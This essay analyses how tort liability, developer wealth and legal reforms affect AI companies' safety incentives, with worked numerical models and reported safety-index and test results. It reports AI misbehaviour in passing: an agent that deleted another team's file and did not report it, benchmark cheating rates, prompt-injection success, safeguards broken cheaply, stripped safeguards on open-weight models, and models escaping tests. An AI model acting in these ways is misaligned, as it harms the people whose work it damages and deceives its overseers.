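Some developers publish their model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run and modify the model. They may attach a licence, but they often charge no fee and don't know who is using the model. They therefore can't charge risky users more, demand proof of insurance or cut off careless users.

Tsoy assumes that an open-weight model comes with only basic safety training, which counts as 1 on the paper's scale. Each travel agency in the example would have to add 9 units of data instead of 7 to reach its preferred level of 10. Safety falls if a paid provider would have made the model safer than the agencies wanted. If the agencies still buy from the provider but could use an open-weight model instead, they can negotiate lower fees, but investment in safety doesn't change.

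Williams and colleagues warn that modifications may be riskier when a developer has released the weights. Suppose a startup removes an open-weight model's safeguards, sells the modified model and goes bankrupt after an accident. The victim could sue the original developer, which would argue that someone else had disabled its safeguards. The rules that protected DuPont especially favour a supplier whose buyer has substantially altered the material. The victim could reply that the developer should have foreseen the removal, because researchers had repeatedly shown that users can easily strip safeguards from open models. It is uncertain which argument would persuade a court.

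The victim may also struggle to prove what happened. A developer that hosts its own model can keep records of what users asked and how the model responded, but an open-weight model runs on other people's computers, so its developer may have no records to hand over.

A developer can't recall model weights that people have already copied, whereas DuPont could stop selling its polymer when the lawsuits arrived. The developer could face suits over those weights for years, like an aircraft maker with thousands of old planes still flying. It therefore has to take its main precautions before release, for example by testing how easily users can remove the safeguards. A rich developer that expects such suits has reason to take these precautions or keep its weights private. A judgment-proof developer has much less reason to do either, so stricter liability could leave more open-weight releases to developers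 that can't pay damages.

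## How the incentives add up for small and large developers

A large developer can defend a lawsuit cheaply, so it pays for a smaller share of the harm it causes than a startup with no advantage over the plaintiff. But a startup can't pay more than it owns. The large developer therefore has less reason to prevent accidents whose damages a startup could pay in full, while the startup may have less reason to prevent much larger ones.

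In the contest model, an accident that does harm H costs a large developer with cheap legal effort 0.44H (0.4375H unrounded), and it costs a defendant on equal terms with the claimant 0.75H. If the startup with $250 million fights on equal terms, it bears three-quarters of any harm, up to $250 million. The table applies these figures to the care model and shows spending on care in millions of dollars, with the resulting chance of an accident in brackets.

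| Harm | Startup | Large developer | Right amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.7 (3.7%) | 1.1 (4.8%) | 2.2 (3.2%) |
| $1 billion | 4 (2%) | 5.6 (1.5%) | 9 (1%) |
| $10 billion | 4 (2%) | 19.9 (0.5%) | 30.6 (0.3%) |

The startup is more careful than the large developer until 0.4375H reaches the startup's $250 million in assets, at a harm (H) of about $571 million. Above that, the large developer is more careful. The reversal point is always about 2.3 times the startup's assets, so for a startup with $20 million it is about $46 million.

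Neither developer spends enough on safety. The large developer's accidents are 1.5 times as likely as they should be, whatever their size, at least for harms it can afford to pay for. The startup's are only 1.2 times as likely as they should be for small harms, but more than six times as likely for a harm of $10 billion. Litigation power therefore moderately weakens incentives for harms of all sizes, while a lack of assets weakens them slightly for small harms and severely for large ones.

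The example's assumptions favor the startup. If a claimant can collect no more than $250 million, only that amount is at stake, and the startup expects to lose about $190 million. It then spends 3.3 on care for any large accident, and the reversal comes at about $430 million.

The table assumes strict liability. Under a perfectly applied negligence rule, a developer spends the right amount on safety as long as ignoring the standard would cost it at least a quarter of the harm. The large developer meets that condition for every harm in the table, and the startup meets it for harms up to $1 billion, so their incentives would differ only for larger accidents.

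Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule also helps when a harm would bankrupt the developer, because extra precautions might persuade a jury to find it not liable. In one example, a developer has $5 billion in assets and a model that could do $200 billion of harm. Basic safety measures cost $10 million and leave a 1% risk of that harm, advanced ones cost $50 million and leave 0.5%, and comprehensive ones cost $200 million and leave 0.1%. Under strict liability, the developer picks the basic measures, which have an expected cost of $60 million, including the 1% chance of losing all its assets. Under negligence, if a court would excuse a developer that took the advanced measures, those would cost only $50 million, so the developer would choose them instead.

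Ramakrishnan thinks negligence liability also gives the developer a significant incentive to take the comprehensive measures, which are best for society. On these figures the incentive is too small, because the comprehensive measures cost $200 million even if they guarantee that the developer pays no damages. If a court treated anything less as negligent, the developer would go back to the basic measures.

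### What the example leaves out

The startup's greater care over small harms depends on victims suing it about as often as they sue the large developer. If they sue it less than 58% as often, the large developer is more careful at every level of harm. That could easily happen, since a lawyer who works for a share of the award has little reason to sue a startup. But a company that can outspend claimants also discourages claims. If the victims of half the large developer's accidents never sued, the reversal point, above which the large developer is more careful, would double to $1.1 billion.

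In the table, both developers have the same number of chances to cause an accident, but a large developer may have a hundred times as many users. Suppose it therefore has a hundred times as many chances of causing a $100 million accident. Because the same testing protects all its users, the large developer would spend 19.9 on care instead of 1.1. The risk would then be 0.5% for each group of users the size of the startup's customer base, compared with 3.7% at the startup. The large developer would still expect 13 times as many accidents in total, but a person would be safer using its product than the startup's.

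Insurance can make a startup more or less careful, depending on the size of the accident. Suppose an insurer covers the startup in full, defends it as cheaply as a large developer could defend itself, and passes on half of any change in risk through the premium. The startup would treat a $1 billion accident as a loss of about $219 million, slightly less than the $250 million it could lose without insurance. It would therefore be a little less careful about that accident, but much more careful about a $10 billion one if the policy covered it.

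Reputational damage matters most for small accidents. If any accident cost the large developer $500 million in lost business, it would spend 6.4 to prevent a $100 million harm, nearly three times the right amount. It would spend only slightly more to prevent a $10 billion harm, 21.1 instead of 19.9.

These omissions make the startup's advantage on small harms doubtful. Its weak incentive to prevent very large harms is more certain, because it follows from the startup's limited assets and holds under any plausible change to the other numbers.

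### How developers compare in practice

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asks outside experts to grade leading AI companies twice a year. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators. The table shows the overall results and those for three of the six areas.

| Developer | Overall grade and score | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
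|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The five American companies face much the same tort law, but their grades run from C+ to F. Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, scored half as high as Anthropic. Z.ai scored about the same as the cloud business of Alibaba, a far larger Chinese company. Size may still matter somewhat, since DeepSeek and Mistral, two of the smaller companies, came last.

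In the index's grades for current harms, Meta did worse than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, even though it faces thousands of suits over harm to children on its social media platforms and US claimants would find the other two much harder to sue. We might expect the opposite if lawsuits made companies careful. The lowest grades in the index are for existential safety, which covers the risk of losing control of advanced AI. These grades fit the theory that developers invest in safety to avoid liability, because liability gives them almost no reason to prevent human extinction. But the grades would also be low if nobody yet knew how to make advanced AI safe.

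The grades reflect what companies do and publish, not what they spend. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, which favours companies with enough staff to write reports. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which owned a large supercomputer in mid-2025 and so could presumably have afforded one.

Tests of the models themselves depend less on paperwork. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests from the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

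In Gray Swan's results from December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's two best models in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5%, four open-weight models in 16.6% to 44.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%. Small differences mean little, because the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

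The differences between one company's models are the best evidence that size explains little. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as the best Gemini 4 model, although both came from the same company, with the same lawyers and money. Developers' rankings also change with the test. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese report on the same tracker, gives results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Two Gemini 4 models did best, with attacks succeeding less than 3% of the time. The rate was 64.7% for a model from Moonshot, a Chinese startup, and 94.3% for one from Nvidia, a much richer company.

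An earlier test supports the same conclusion. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, compared the cost of making four models help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI broke the safeguards on xAI's and Google's models for less than $300 each, while those on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences other developers already use. Google could afford those defences, so lack of money can't explain why its model failed.

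This evidence comes mainly from companies that train their own advanced models. Even Mistral and Z.ai are probably much richer than the startup in the example, and the index doesn't cover the many small firms that build products on someone else's model. The evidence therefore can't test the prediction that the poorest developers neglect large harms, but it does count against the simpler idea that a developer's size largely determines how careful it is.

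### Motives other than damages

Pressure from business customers may explain the cheating results better than tort law does. A company that gives an agent access to its own files suffers directly if the agent deletes the wrong one. Its contract probably caps what it can recover, but it can switch to a different model. A developer therefore has a commercial reason to reduce cheating, even if it never expects to pay damages for it. Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers, such as an attack that someone else carries out with the same model.

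Concern for reputation has a similar limit as a deterrent. Ramakrishnan cites research on corporate wrongdoing finding that bad publicity from lawsuits deters companies more than the money they lose. But part of the damage from a disaster would fall on competitors. Trout compares this to Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania that hurt the whole industry. If an AI disaster cost five equal companies $10 billion each in lost business, the one responsible would count only its own $10 billion. A startup with few customers would have even less business to lose.

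Regulators put pressure mainly on the largest developers. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Governments can apply this pressure before anyone is hurt, and developers can't escape it by having a better legal department. But regulation doesn't guarantee good practice. The Future of Life Institute calls the European Union a leader in AI safety regulation, yet the EU's top developer, Mistral, came last in the index.

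Founders' beliefs probably explain some of the differences between companies of similar size. The institute criticizes Mistral's leaders, for example, for playing down the risks of advanced AI. It also found that public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were more reassuring than their companies' conduct justified, so founders' statements don't reliably show how much their companies spend on safety. Trout expects overconfidence in a young industry full of startups, and a single overconfident developer could release a dangerous model. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the same kind of model safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one will.

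Unlike most of these motives, competition discourages care, because time spent on testing gives a rival the chance to release first. If the delay doubled the cost of care, the large developer in the example would reduce its care against a $1 billion accident from 5.6 units to 3.7, which is less than the startup buys if it isn't racing. Several complaints against OpenAI allege that it moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI says its testing was thorough.

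The companies with the best grades are under this pressure too. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that voluntary safety is eroding before governments have replaced it. A developer that paused alone would bear all the losses from the delay, while its competitors could keep developing.

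Liability can make the race worse when a company is in financial trouble. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has already caused an accident it can't pay for. Before the case reaches judgment, the developer's best hope of survival may be a risky new product that earns enough to cover the damages. If the product causes a second accident, the developer loses little more than it was already going to lose. This temptation would arise sooner at a startup, but a rich developer could face it after a big enough disaster.

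### Whether liability discourages research into new risks

Liability gives developers the strongest reason to take precautions whose absence a claimant could easily point to afterwards. After a teenager's suicide, lawyers can ask why an app had no age checks or parental controls, and what its competitors had. Ramakrishnan notes that under negligence a company's own lawyers can argue for following best practice, because doing so may protect the company in court. These incentives work for harms that people already understand, but they are much weaker for risks that nobody has yet investigated.

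Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of a lawsuit may discourage companies from investigating the dangers of their products. A company that studies a danger creates records that could help a claimant show that its product caused the harm and that it knew about the danger. Evidence that it knew could expose the company to punitive damages, which are awarded to punish a defendant on top of compensation for the harm.

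Suppose the large developer's model has a 2% chance of causing a $1 billion accident. For $1 million, the developer could investigate the problem and halve the risk. An accident would cost the developer about $440 million, so the investigation would reduce its total expected cost from $8.8 million to $5.4 million. But if the investigation's records doubled what the developer had to pay after an accident, its total expected cost would instead be $9.8 million. The developer would then do better not to investigate, even though spending $1 million would prevent $10 million of expected harm.

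The startup has less to fear from its own records, because punitive damages can't take more than its $250 million. Rich developers may therefore be the most discouraged from studying new risks, even though they have the models and the staff to do it. This is particularly worrying in AI, because most of the technical expertise is inside those companies. Makers of cars or chemicals have similar reasons not to look for problems, but regulators can order them to test their products and report the results.

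Strict liability would not solve the problem, because evidence of carelessness could still lead to punitive damages. The claimant would also have to prove that the product caused the harm. Ramakrishnan points out that this requirement could favour releasing a model's weights, since victims would find it harder to trace an attack to the model. Under negligence, a jury might at least hold the riskier form of release against the developer.

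Testing can also help a developer in court. When the Raines sued over their son's suicide, OpenAI answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including for its effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. A developer that had tested nothing couldn't make this defence. But the defence works best when the tests find no problem or the developer fixes what they find, so it gives a company little reason to look for a danger it doesn't know how to fix.

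Lawsuits can also bring out information companies would rather keep private. A claimant who has to prove negligence has good reason to examine a company's safety tests and its internal arguments about them. Ramakrishnan cites a study of the car industry that found private lawsuits played a direct part in starting recalls. But this benefit usually comes after someone has been hurt, and a lawsuit can't uncover the results of a test the company never ran.

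Developers do sometimes publish damaging findings. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in August that two more of its models had escaped from tests. The three companies with the best overall grades in the safety index also got their highest marks for information sharing, although all three are obvious targets for lawsuits. If liability discourages disclosure, other motives evidently sometimes outweigh it.

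The July attack on Hugging Face is less encouraging. Faisal reports that Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on July 16, five days before OpenAI confirmed its involvement. The states suing OpenAI now rely partly on its admissions, which a company that never looked for problems would not have been able to make.

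## Legal changes that would narrow the gap

No single reform would make both large and small developers careful enough. Easier lawsuits would raise what a large developer expects to pay, but they wouldn't give a startup more to lose in a serious accident. To make a startup more careful about large harms, lawmakers have to put someone else's money at risk or require precautions in advance.

### Making more claims worth bringing

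Class actions matter most when an accident harms many people slightly. In the contest model, someone who lost $1,000 to a computer worm could expect to gain only about $62 by suing a large developer, so nobody would sue. A class action combining a million of these claims would be worth about $62 million. The accident would then cost the developer about $440 million instead of nothing, and in the care model the developer would spend $5.6 million on prevention instead of nothing.

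Critics often complain that class actions enrich lawyers rather than victims. Fitzpatrick (2010), in *An Empirical Study of Class Action Settlements and Their Fee Awards*, examined the 688 class settlements that federal judges approved in 2006 and 2007. Lawyers received about 15% of the $33 billion in those settlements, but the rest did not necessarily reach victims. *Consumers and Class Actions* (Federal Trade Commission, 2019) found that in the median settlement that required class members to file a claim for payment, only 9% filed one.

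Deterrence depends on how much the developer pays, not on who receives the money. A settlement that went entirely to lawyers would encourage as much care as one of the same size that reached every victim. But the lawyers might accept a low settlement in return for a generous fee, and the developer would then pay too little. This is partly why class settlements need a judge's approval.

In individual injury suits, a lawyer can keep a bigger share of the award without leaving the client worse off. In the contest model, a specialist lawyer who keeps a third wins 25% of the time against a large developer, so the client expects to receive a sixth of the harm, H. A lawyer who keeps half works harder and wins 33% of the time, so the client still expects a sixth. The lawyer earns more, and the developer's expected cost from the accident rises from 0.44H to 0.56H. A cap on lawyers' shares could therefore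 protect developers more than clients.

Lawsuits are still an expensive way to pay victims. Studdert and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, reviewed 1,452 claims and found 54 cents of legal and administrative costs for every dollar of compensation. Suits over AI injuries probably need at least as much expert evidence.

Litigation finance can ease a victim's need for money during a case. An outside investor advances cash or pays the costs, and takes a share if the claim succeeds. The victim in the earlier example has an even chance of winning $1 million but would accept a certain $300,000. If an investor advances $100,000 in return for $250,000 from any award, the victim can pay the medical bills and wait for a better offer. The victim then receives $475,000 on average, including the advance. But someone who will owe $250,000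 has little reason to accept a settlement near that amount, so funding can also prolong cases.

The effect of fee-shifting depends on which side must pay the other's legal fees if it loses. Suppose a claimant has a 60% chance of winning $50,000, and legal fees would be $40,000 for the claimant and $100,000 for the developer. If each side pays its own fees, the claimant expects to lose $10,000 by suing. If a losing developer must also pay the claimant's fees, the claimant expects to gain $14,000. If whoever loses pays both sides' fees, the claimant expects to lose $26,000, mostly because of the risk of paying the developer's fees.

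From 1980 to 1985, Florida made the losing side in medical malpractice cases pay the winner's legal fees. Hughes and Snyder (1995), in *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules*, found that claimants dropped more claims under this rule, while those who persisted won more often and received more. The rule seems to have screened out weak claims, but it would also screen out strong claims by people who couldn't risk a large bill.

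These reforms would mostly affect large developers. Class action lawyers and litigation funders want defendants that can pay a large award, so a startup with $2 million in the bank would still be a poor target even if claimants could get funding. State attorneys general don't need a large award, so they are better placed to pursue small companies.

### Making carelessness easier to prove

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, while American courts haven't settled whether software is one. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

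The directive also makes that proof easier. A claimant who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

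Requiring disclosure is a bigger change in Europe than it would be in the United States, where claimants can already demand a company's internal documents. In many European countries, claimants previously had little power to make a company hand over its safety tests. But the directive compensates only individuals, so a business that loses records because of a faulty AI agent has to rely on its contract.

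The directive protects small software companies in one respect. A small company that supplies a component can get the manufacturer that uses the component to agree not to seek reimbursement from it after paying a victim. But the victim can still sue the small company directly, and disclosure will be a greater burden for it than for a company with a legal department.

Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for American negligence law. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the claimant could reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could then find for the claimant but wouldn't have to. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

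Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), courts can already treat an accident as evidence of negligence if it is of a kind that usually results from negligence. One traditional test is whether the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, but this is little help when millions of people use the model. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts instead ask whether the model did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or whether it violated a clear expectation of safety.

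The doctrine would help most with claims that are barely worth bringing. In the contest model, having to buy a $70,000 expert report is enough to stop someone with a $1 million loss from suing a large developer. If the report isn't needed, the person sues and the developer faces a cost of about $440,000.

It would also help claimants who can't find an expert at any price. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the organisations that test models independently. These founders may still own shares in those companies, and their organisations depend on the companies for access to models. Academics also have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

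A malfunction rule does less for victims of misuse, since a model that helps a criminal write code may be working just as it does for honest programmers. The rule could also be harsh on a startup that has fine-tuned another company's model, because the startup may not know why the model malfunctioned and so be unable to rebut the inference.

Under a comparable rule in the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, claimants could use circumstantial evidence to support an inference that an AI product was defective, according to Barnes & Thornburg. The bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, as Bexis (2025) points out, although that is the part of American product law where liability is fully strict.

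### Strict liability for the largest developers

A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would go further for the few companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, making them strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A worm that did $1,000 of damage to each of a million computers would just meet the property damage threshold.

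The bill would allow class actions and forbid forced arbitration, which would make it harder for large developers to outlast plaintiffs. It would exempt startups and other companies that build on someone else's model, and it would void contracts that make them cover a frontier developer's losses. Such a contract is worth little to the developer after a catastrophe, but it could bankrupt the startup. A developer that published its model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving modified versions.

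In the care model, strict liability and a perfectly applied negligence rule lead a solvent developer to take the same care. The bill would therefore improve safety mainly because victims would no longer have to prove negligence. It would do little about a $1 trillion disaster, because no developer could pay the damages.

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because AI models greatly benefit people who never pay the developer. Suppose a tool for finding software flaws would earn its developer $5 million, give everyone else $100 million in better security, and cause $20 million in expected harm through misuse. Releasing it would benefit society, but a strictly liable developer would withhold it to avoid an expected loss of $15 million. Under negligence, a court could decide that releasing the tool was reasonable.

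Shavell and Gabriel Weil, another liability scholar, reply that governments should subsidise useful activities instead of excusing them from liability. But a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's decision about this tool. Ramakrishnan argues that the subsidy would have to reward specific capabilities in specific circumstances, which no legislature is likely to manage. Limiting strict liability to dangerous capabilities doesn't fully solve the problem either, because someone must decide whether finding flaws in simple code is dangerous or only finding them in sophisticated code is. The Future of Life Institute's bill avoids part of that difficulty by basing liability on the harm instead of the capability.

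### Punitive damages for disasters that didn't happen

Weil's own proposal, in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, is meant to address harms that no court could make a company pay for. When an accident does modest harm but could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe. The developer would then pay for that risk while it is still solvent.

Suppose a developer that spends nothing on care has a 10% chance of a $100 million accident and a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and that spending on care reduces both chances by the same proportion. If the developer has $131 billion, it can't pay the other $869 billion in damages for the catastrophe. Since the small accident is 100 times as likely, a court could make the developer take that shortfall into account by adding a hundredth of it, $8.69 billion, to the damages for each small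 accident.

The table shows how this would change care. The middle row applies a limit that the US Supreme Court suggested in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), when it said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional.

| Damages for the small accident | Startup with $250 million: care, chance of catastrophe | Developer with $131 billion: care, chance of catastrophe |
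|---|---|---|
| Compensation only | $2.2 million, 1 in 3,200 | $10.9 million, 1 in 11,900 |
| Punitive damages of nine times compensation | $4.0 million, 1 in 5,000 | $14.2 million, 1 in 15,200 |
| Full punitive damages | $4.0 million, 1 in 5,000 | $30.8 million, 1 in 31,800 |

Full punitive damages give the rich developer exactly the right incentive, because they lead it to spend $30.8 million on safety, the amount that would minimise the total cost to society. The usual constitutional limit on punitive damages would remove most of this benefit. The startup can't lose more than $250 million, so raising the award beyond that doesn't change its incentive. Weil's proposal would make large developers much more careful but would leave most of the startup's problem unsolved.

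Courts would also have to change the grounds for punitive damages, which now generally require malice or recklessness, and find a way to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. If a jury thought the catastrophe was a tenth as likely as the small accident, instead of a hundredth, it would award about $87 billion.

The developer might also prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. A filter that stops a model's clumsy attacks, for example, may not stop a more capable model that hides its intentions. The developer would then stop paying punitive damages, even though the risk they were meant to cover had not changed. Weil's approach works best when the same precaution prevents both the small accidents and the catastrophe.

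Large punitive awards also give a company more reason not to investigate its risks, since its own estimates would be the best evidence against it. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could penalise ignorance too, by making a developer that harmed someone pay extra damages if it had not looked for the danger and disclosed it, or had not hired independent experts to investigate.

This could reverse the result in the previous section's example, where the expected cost was $9.8 million for investigating and $8.8 million for staying ignorant. If ignorance doubled what the developer paid after an accident, the expected cost of staying ignorant would rise to $17.6 million, and the developer would investigate.

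Ramakrishnan also suggests making directors and officers personally liable for damages if their company causes a catastrophe without having employed independent investigators. This would affect even a company with no money. Its directors and officers couldn't pay for a catastrophe, but the risk of losing a house would give a founder a reason to hire investigators, which limited liability otherwise removes. Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these penalties would fully offset the incentive to avoid looking for risks.

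### Making rivals cover the shortfall

Under Friedman's proposal for shared residual liability, a developer that caused a catastrophe would pay what it could and its competitors would pay the rest. American insurers already have a similar arrangement. When one fails, state guaranty associations collect money from the others to pay its policyholders.

Friedman expects developers to monitor each other because each would be exposed to the others' mistakes. They might agree on safety practices and outside audits, or share tools that keep models under control. Developers now have little reason to share such tools, since they can't easily charge for software that others can copy. Sharing could particularly help small developers, which can't afford to build their own.

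But a developer could also reduce its exposure by driving a risky competitor out of business. Suppose a company with $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a $110 billion disaster. A large rival would owe 40% of the $100 billion shortfall, so its expected cost is $400 million a year. If it spends $50 million on safety tools that halve the smaller company's risk, it saves $200 million. If it spends the same amount driving that company out, it saves the full $400 million and may win the company's customers too.

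Excluding the smaller company is therefore more profitable for its rivals wherever they can do it. For example, they might agree on an audit standard that only companies with hundreds of safety staff could meet. Exclusion would be less attractive if the smaller company's staff and customers moved to a foreign developer outside the scheme, though the rivals would no longer owe anything for accidents there.

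Antitrust law is one obstacle to such an agreement, and Friedman suggests the statute could include an exemption for safety cooperation. The details of that exemption would largely determine whether large developers help small ones or exclude them. Lawmakers could exempt sharing tools and test results, but still allow challenges to companies that refuse to deal with a competitor or set standards it can't meet.

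The scheme also divides the bill poorly. Friedman wants each company's share to reflect its riskiness, but the proposed inputs, such as computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its AI revenue, mostly measure size. A company could lower its share by selling fewer products but not by doubling its safety testing. Insurers and auditors could supply better measures, but they would have to know how dangerous each model is.

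Small members might be worse off than under ordinary tort law. If a startup with $250 million owed 1% of an $869 billion shortfall, its bill would be $8.7 billion, and it would go bankrupt because of another company's accident. A startup has little chance of influencing the safety of a company a thousand times its size.

Friedman's simplest answer to moral hazard is to have rivals pay only once the company that caused the disaster has run out of money, which would leave that company's incentives unchanged. He worries, however, that this would destroy companies whose safety research is valuable, and considers having rivals pay sooner. If they paid everything above $50 billion, a developer with $131 billion would treat a $131 billion accident as a $50 billion one, and its accident risk would be 1.6 times the right level on the model's curve. Making the developer repay its rivals over time would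 restore some of the incentive.

Even the whole industry might not have enough money to pay for the largest disasters. If members could raise $4 trillion between them and acted like a single careful company, the risk of a $16 trillion disaster would be twice the right level, compared with 11 times for the developer with $131 billion. Real competitors wouldn't cooperate so closely, and the scheme would change nothing unless victims could win the original case.

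### Thresholds, safe harbours and shields

Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small developers by exempting them from a law or by protecting those that meet certain conditions. A liability shield is broader and protects a company from some kinds of claim altogether. Not all of these measures favour small companies.

Illinois' SB 3444, for example, would shield large developers from some liability. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), developers of frontier models would be liable for critical harms only if they caused them intentionally or recklessly. The New American's *OpenAI Backs Bill Shielding AI Firms From Liability in Mass-harm Scenarios* quotes a threshold of more than 10²⁶ operations or $100 million in computing costs. A startup that fine-tuned such a model for a clinic could still face an ordinary negligence suit.

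OpenAI supported SB 3444. *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI executive Chris Lehane later called the company's blanket support an oversight and said it had never backed the liability shield. Anthropic backed a competing bill that would have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death or serious distress. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, and by April it had got no further than a Senate committee.

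The federal bills mostly point towards more liability. The table shows whom the main ones cover.

| Proposal | Companies covered | Effect on claims | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers and deployers of any size | Treats AI systems as products | Introduced in 2025 |
| Lummis bill | Developers whose AI is used by professionals | Shields them unless they were reckless or wilful | Introduced in 2025 |
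| Trump America AI Act | Developers and deployers | Creates a duty to prevent foreseeable harm | Draft, March 2026 |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators of agents | Adds civil and criminal liability for hacking | Introduced in autumn 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers of agents | Makes it easier for third parties to sue | Draft, October 2026 |

Support for liability crosses party lines. Republican senator Josh Hawley wrote his bill with Democrat Chris Murphy (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*), but Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) attributes the CLAIM Act to House Democrat Lori Trahan. The Trump America AI Act would also override some state AI laws, though Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed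 Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that it would let states adopt stronger protections.

Republican senator Cynthia Lummis wants to protect developers from liability when trained professionals such as doctors use their AI. Her office argued that old liability rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk", according to NBC News. This protection would shift the loss to the professional, who can check the AI's advice but can't retrain the model.

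None of these federal proposals has become law, and any that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing new bills on liability and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

Whether a safe harbour weakens safety depends on its conditions. In the care model, the right amount to spend on preventing a $1 billion accident is $9 million. If the safe harbour required spending that amount on effective precautions, the large developer would spend it, because its total expected cost would otherwise be $12.2 million. If the safe harbour required only publishing a safety plan that cost $500,000 to write, the developer would publish the plan, and the threat of damages would give it no reason to do more.

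Small developers need protection from legal bills more than from damages. Ramakrishnan notes that judges can already dismiss negligence claims early if the company owed no duty or no reasonable jury could find it careless. If judges did this more often with weak claims, careful startups would spend less on legal fees, and careless ones would still have to pay for the accidents they cause.

### When rules work better than liability

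*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation that applies before any harm occurs. Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and it is cheaper to run because courts act only after an accident. Regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or when victims might not sue.

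An example shows how much the answer depends on a developer's wealth. Suppose one developer could cause a $100 million accident and another a $10 billion accident, and a regulator can't tell which is which. The best it can do is require both to spend $21.5 million on care, which is far too much for the first developer and too little for the second.

| Policy | Total cost to society |
|---|---|
| Liability, if both developers can pay in full | $68 million |
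| Liability, if both can pay but defend lawsuits cheaply | $74 million |
| The same rule for both | $88 million |
| Liability, if each has only $250 million | $209 million |

Liability works better than the crude rule if the developers are rich, even though legal effort is cheap for them. If they are startups, the rule works much better, because under liability the more dangerous startup would spend only $4 million on safety. A regulator that could tell the two apart would do even better.

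Current state laws put most of their requirements on the richest developers. California's SB 53 covers companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties, which include publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The other companies have lighter duties, and a startup that adapts one of these models usually has none.

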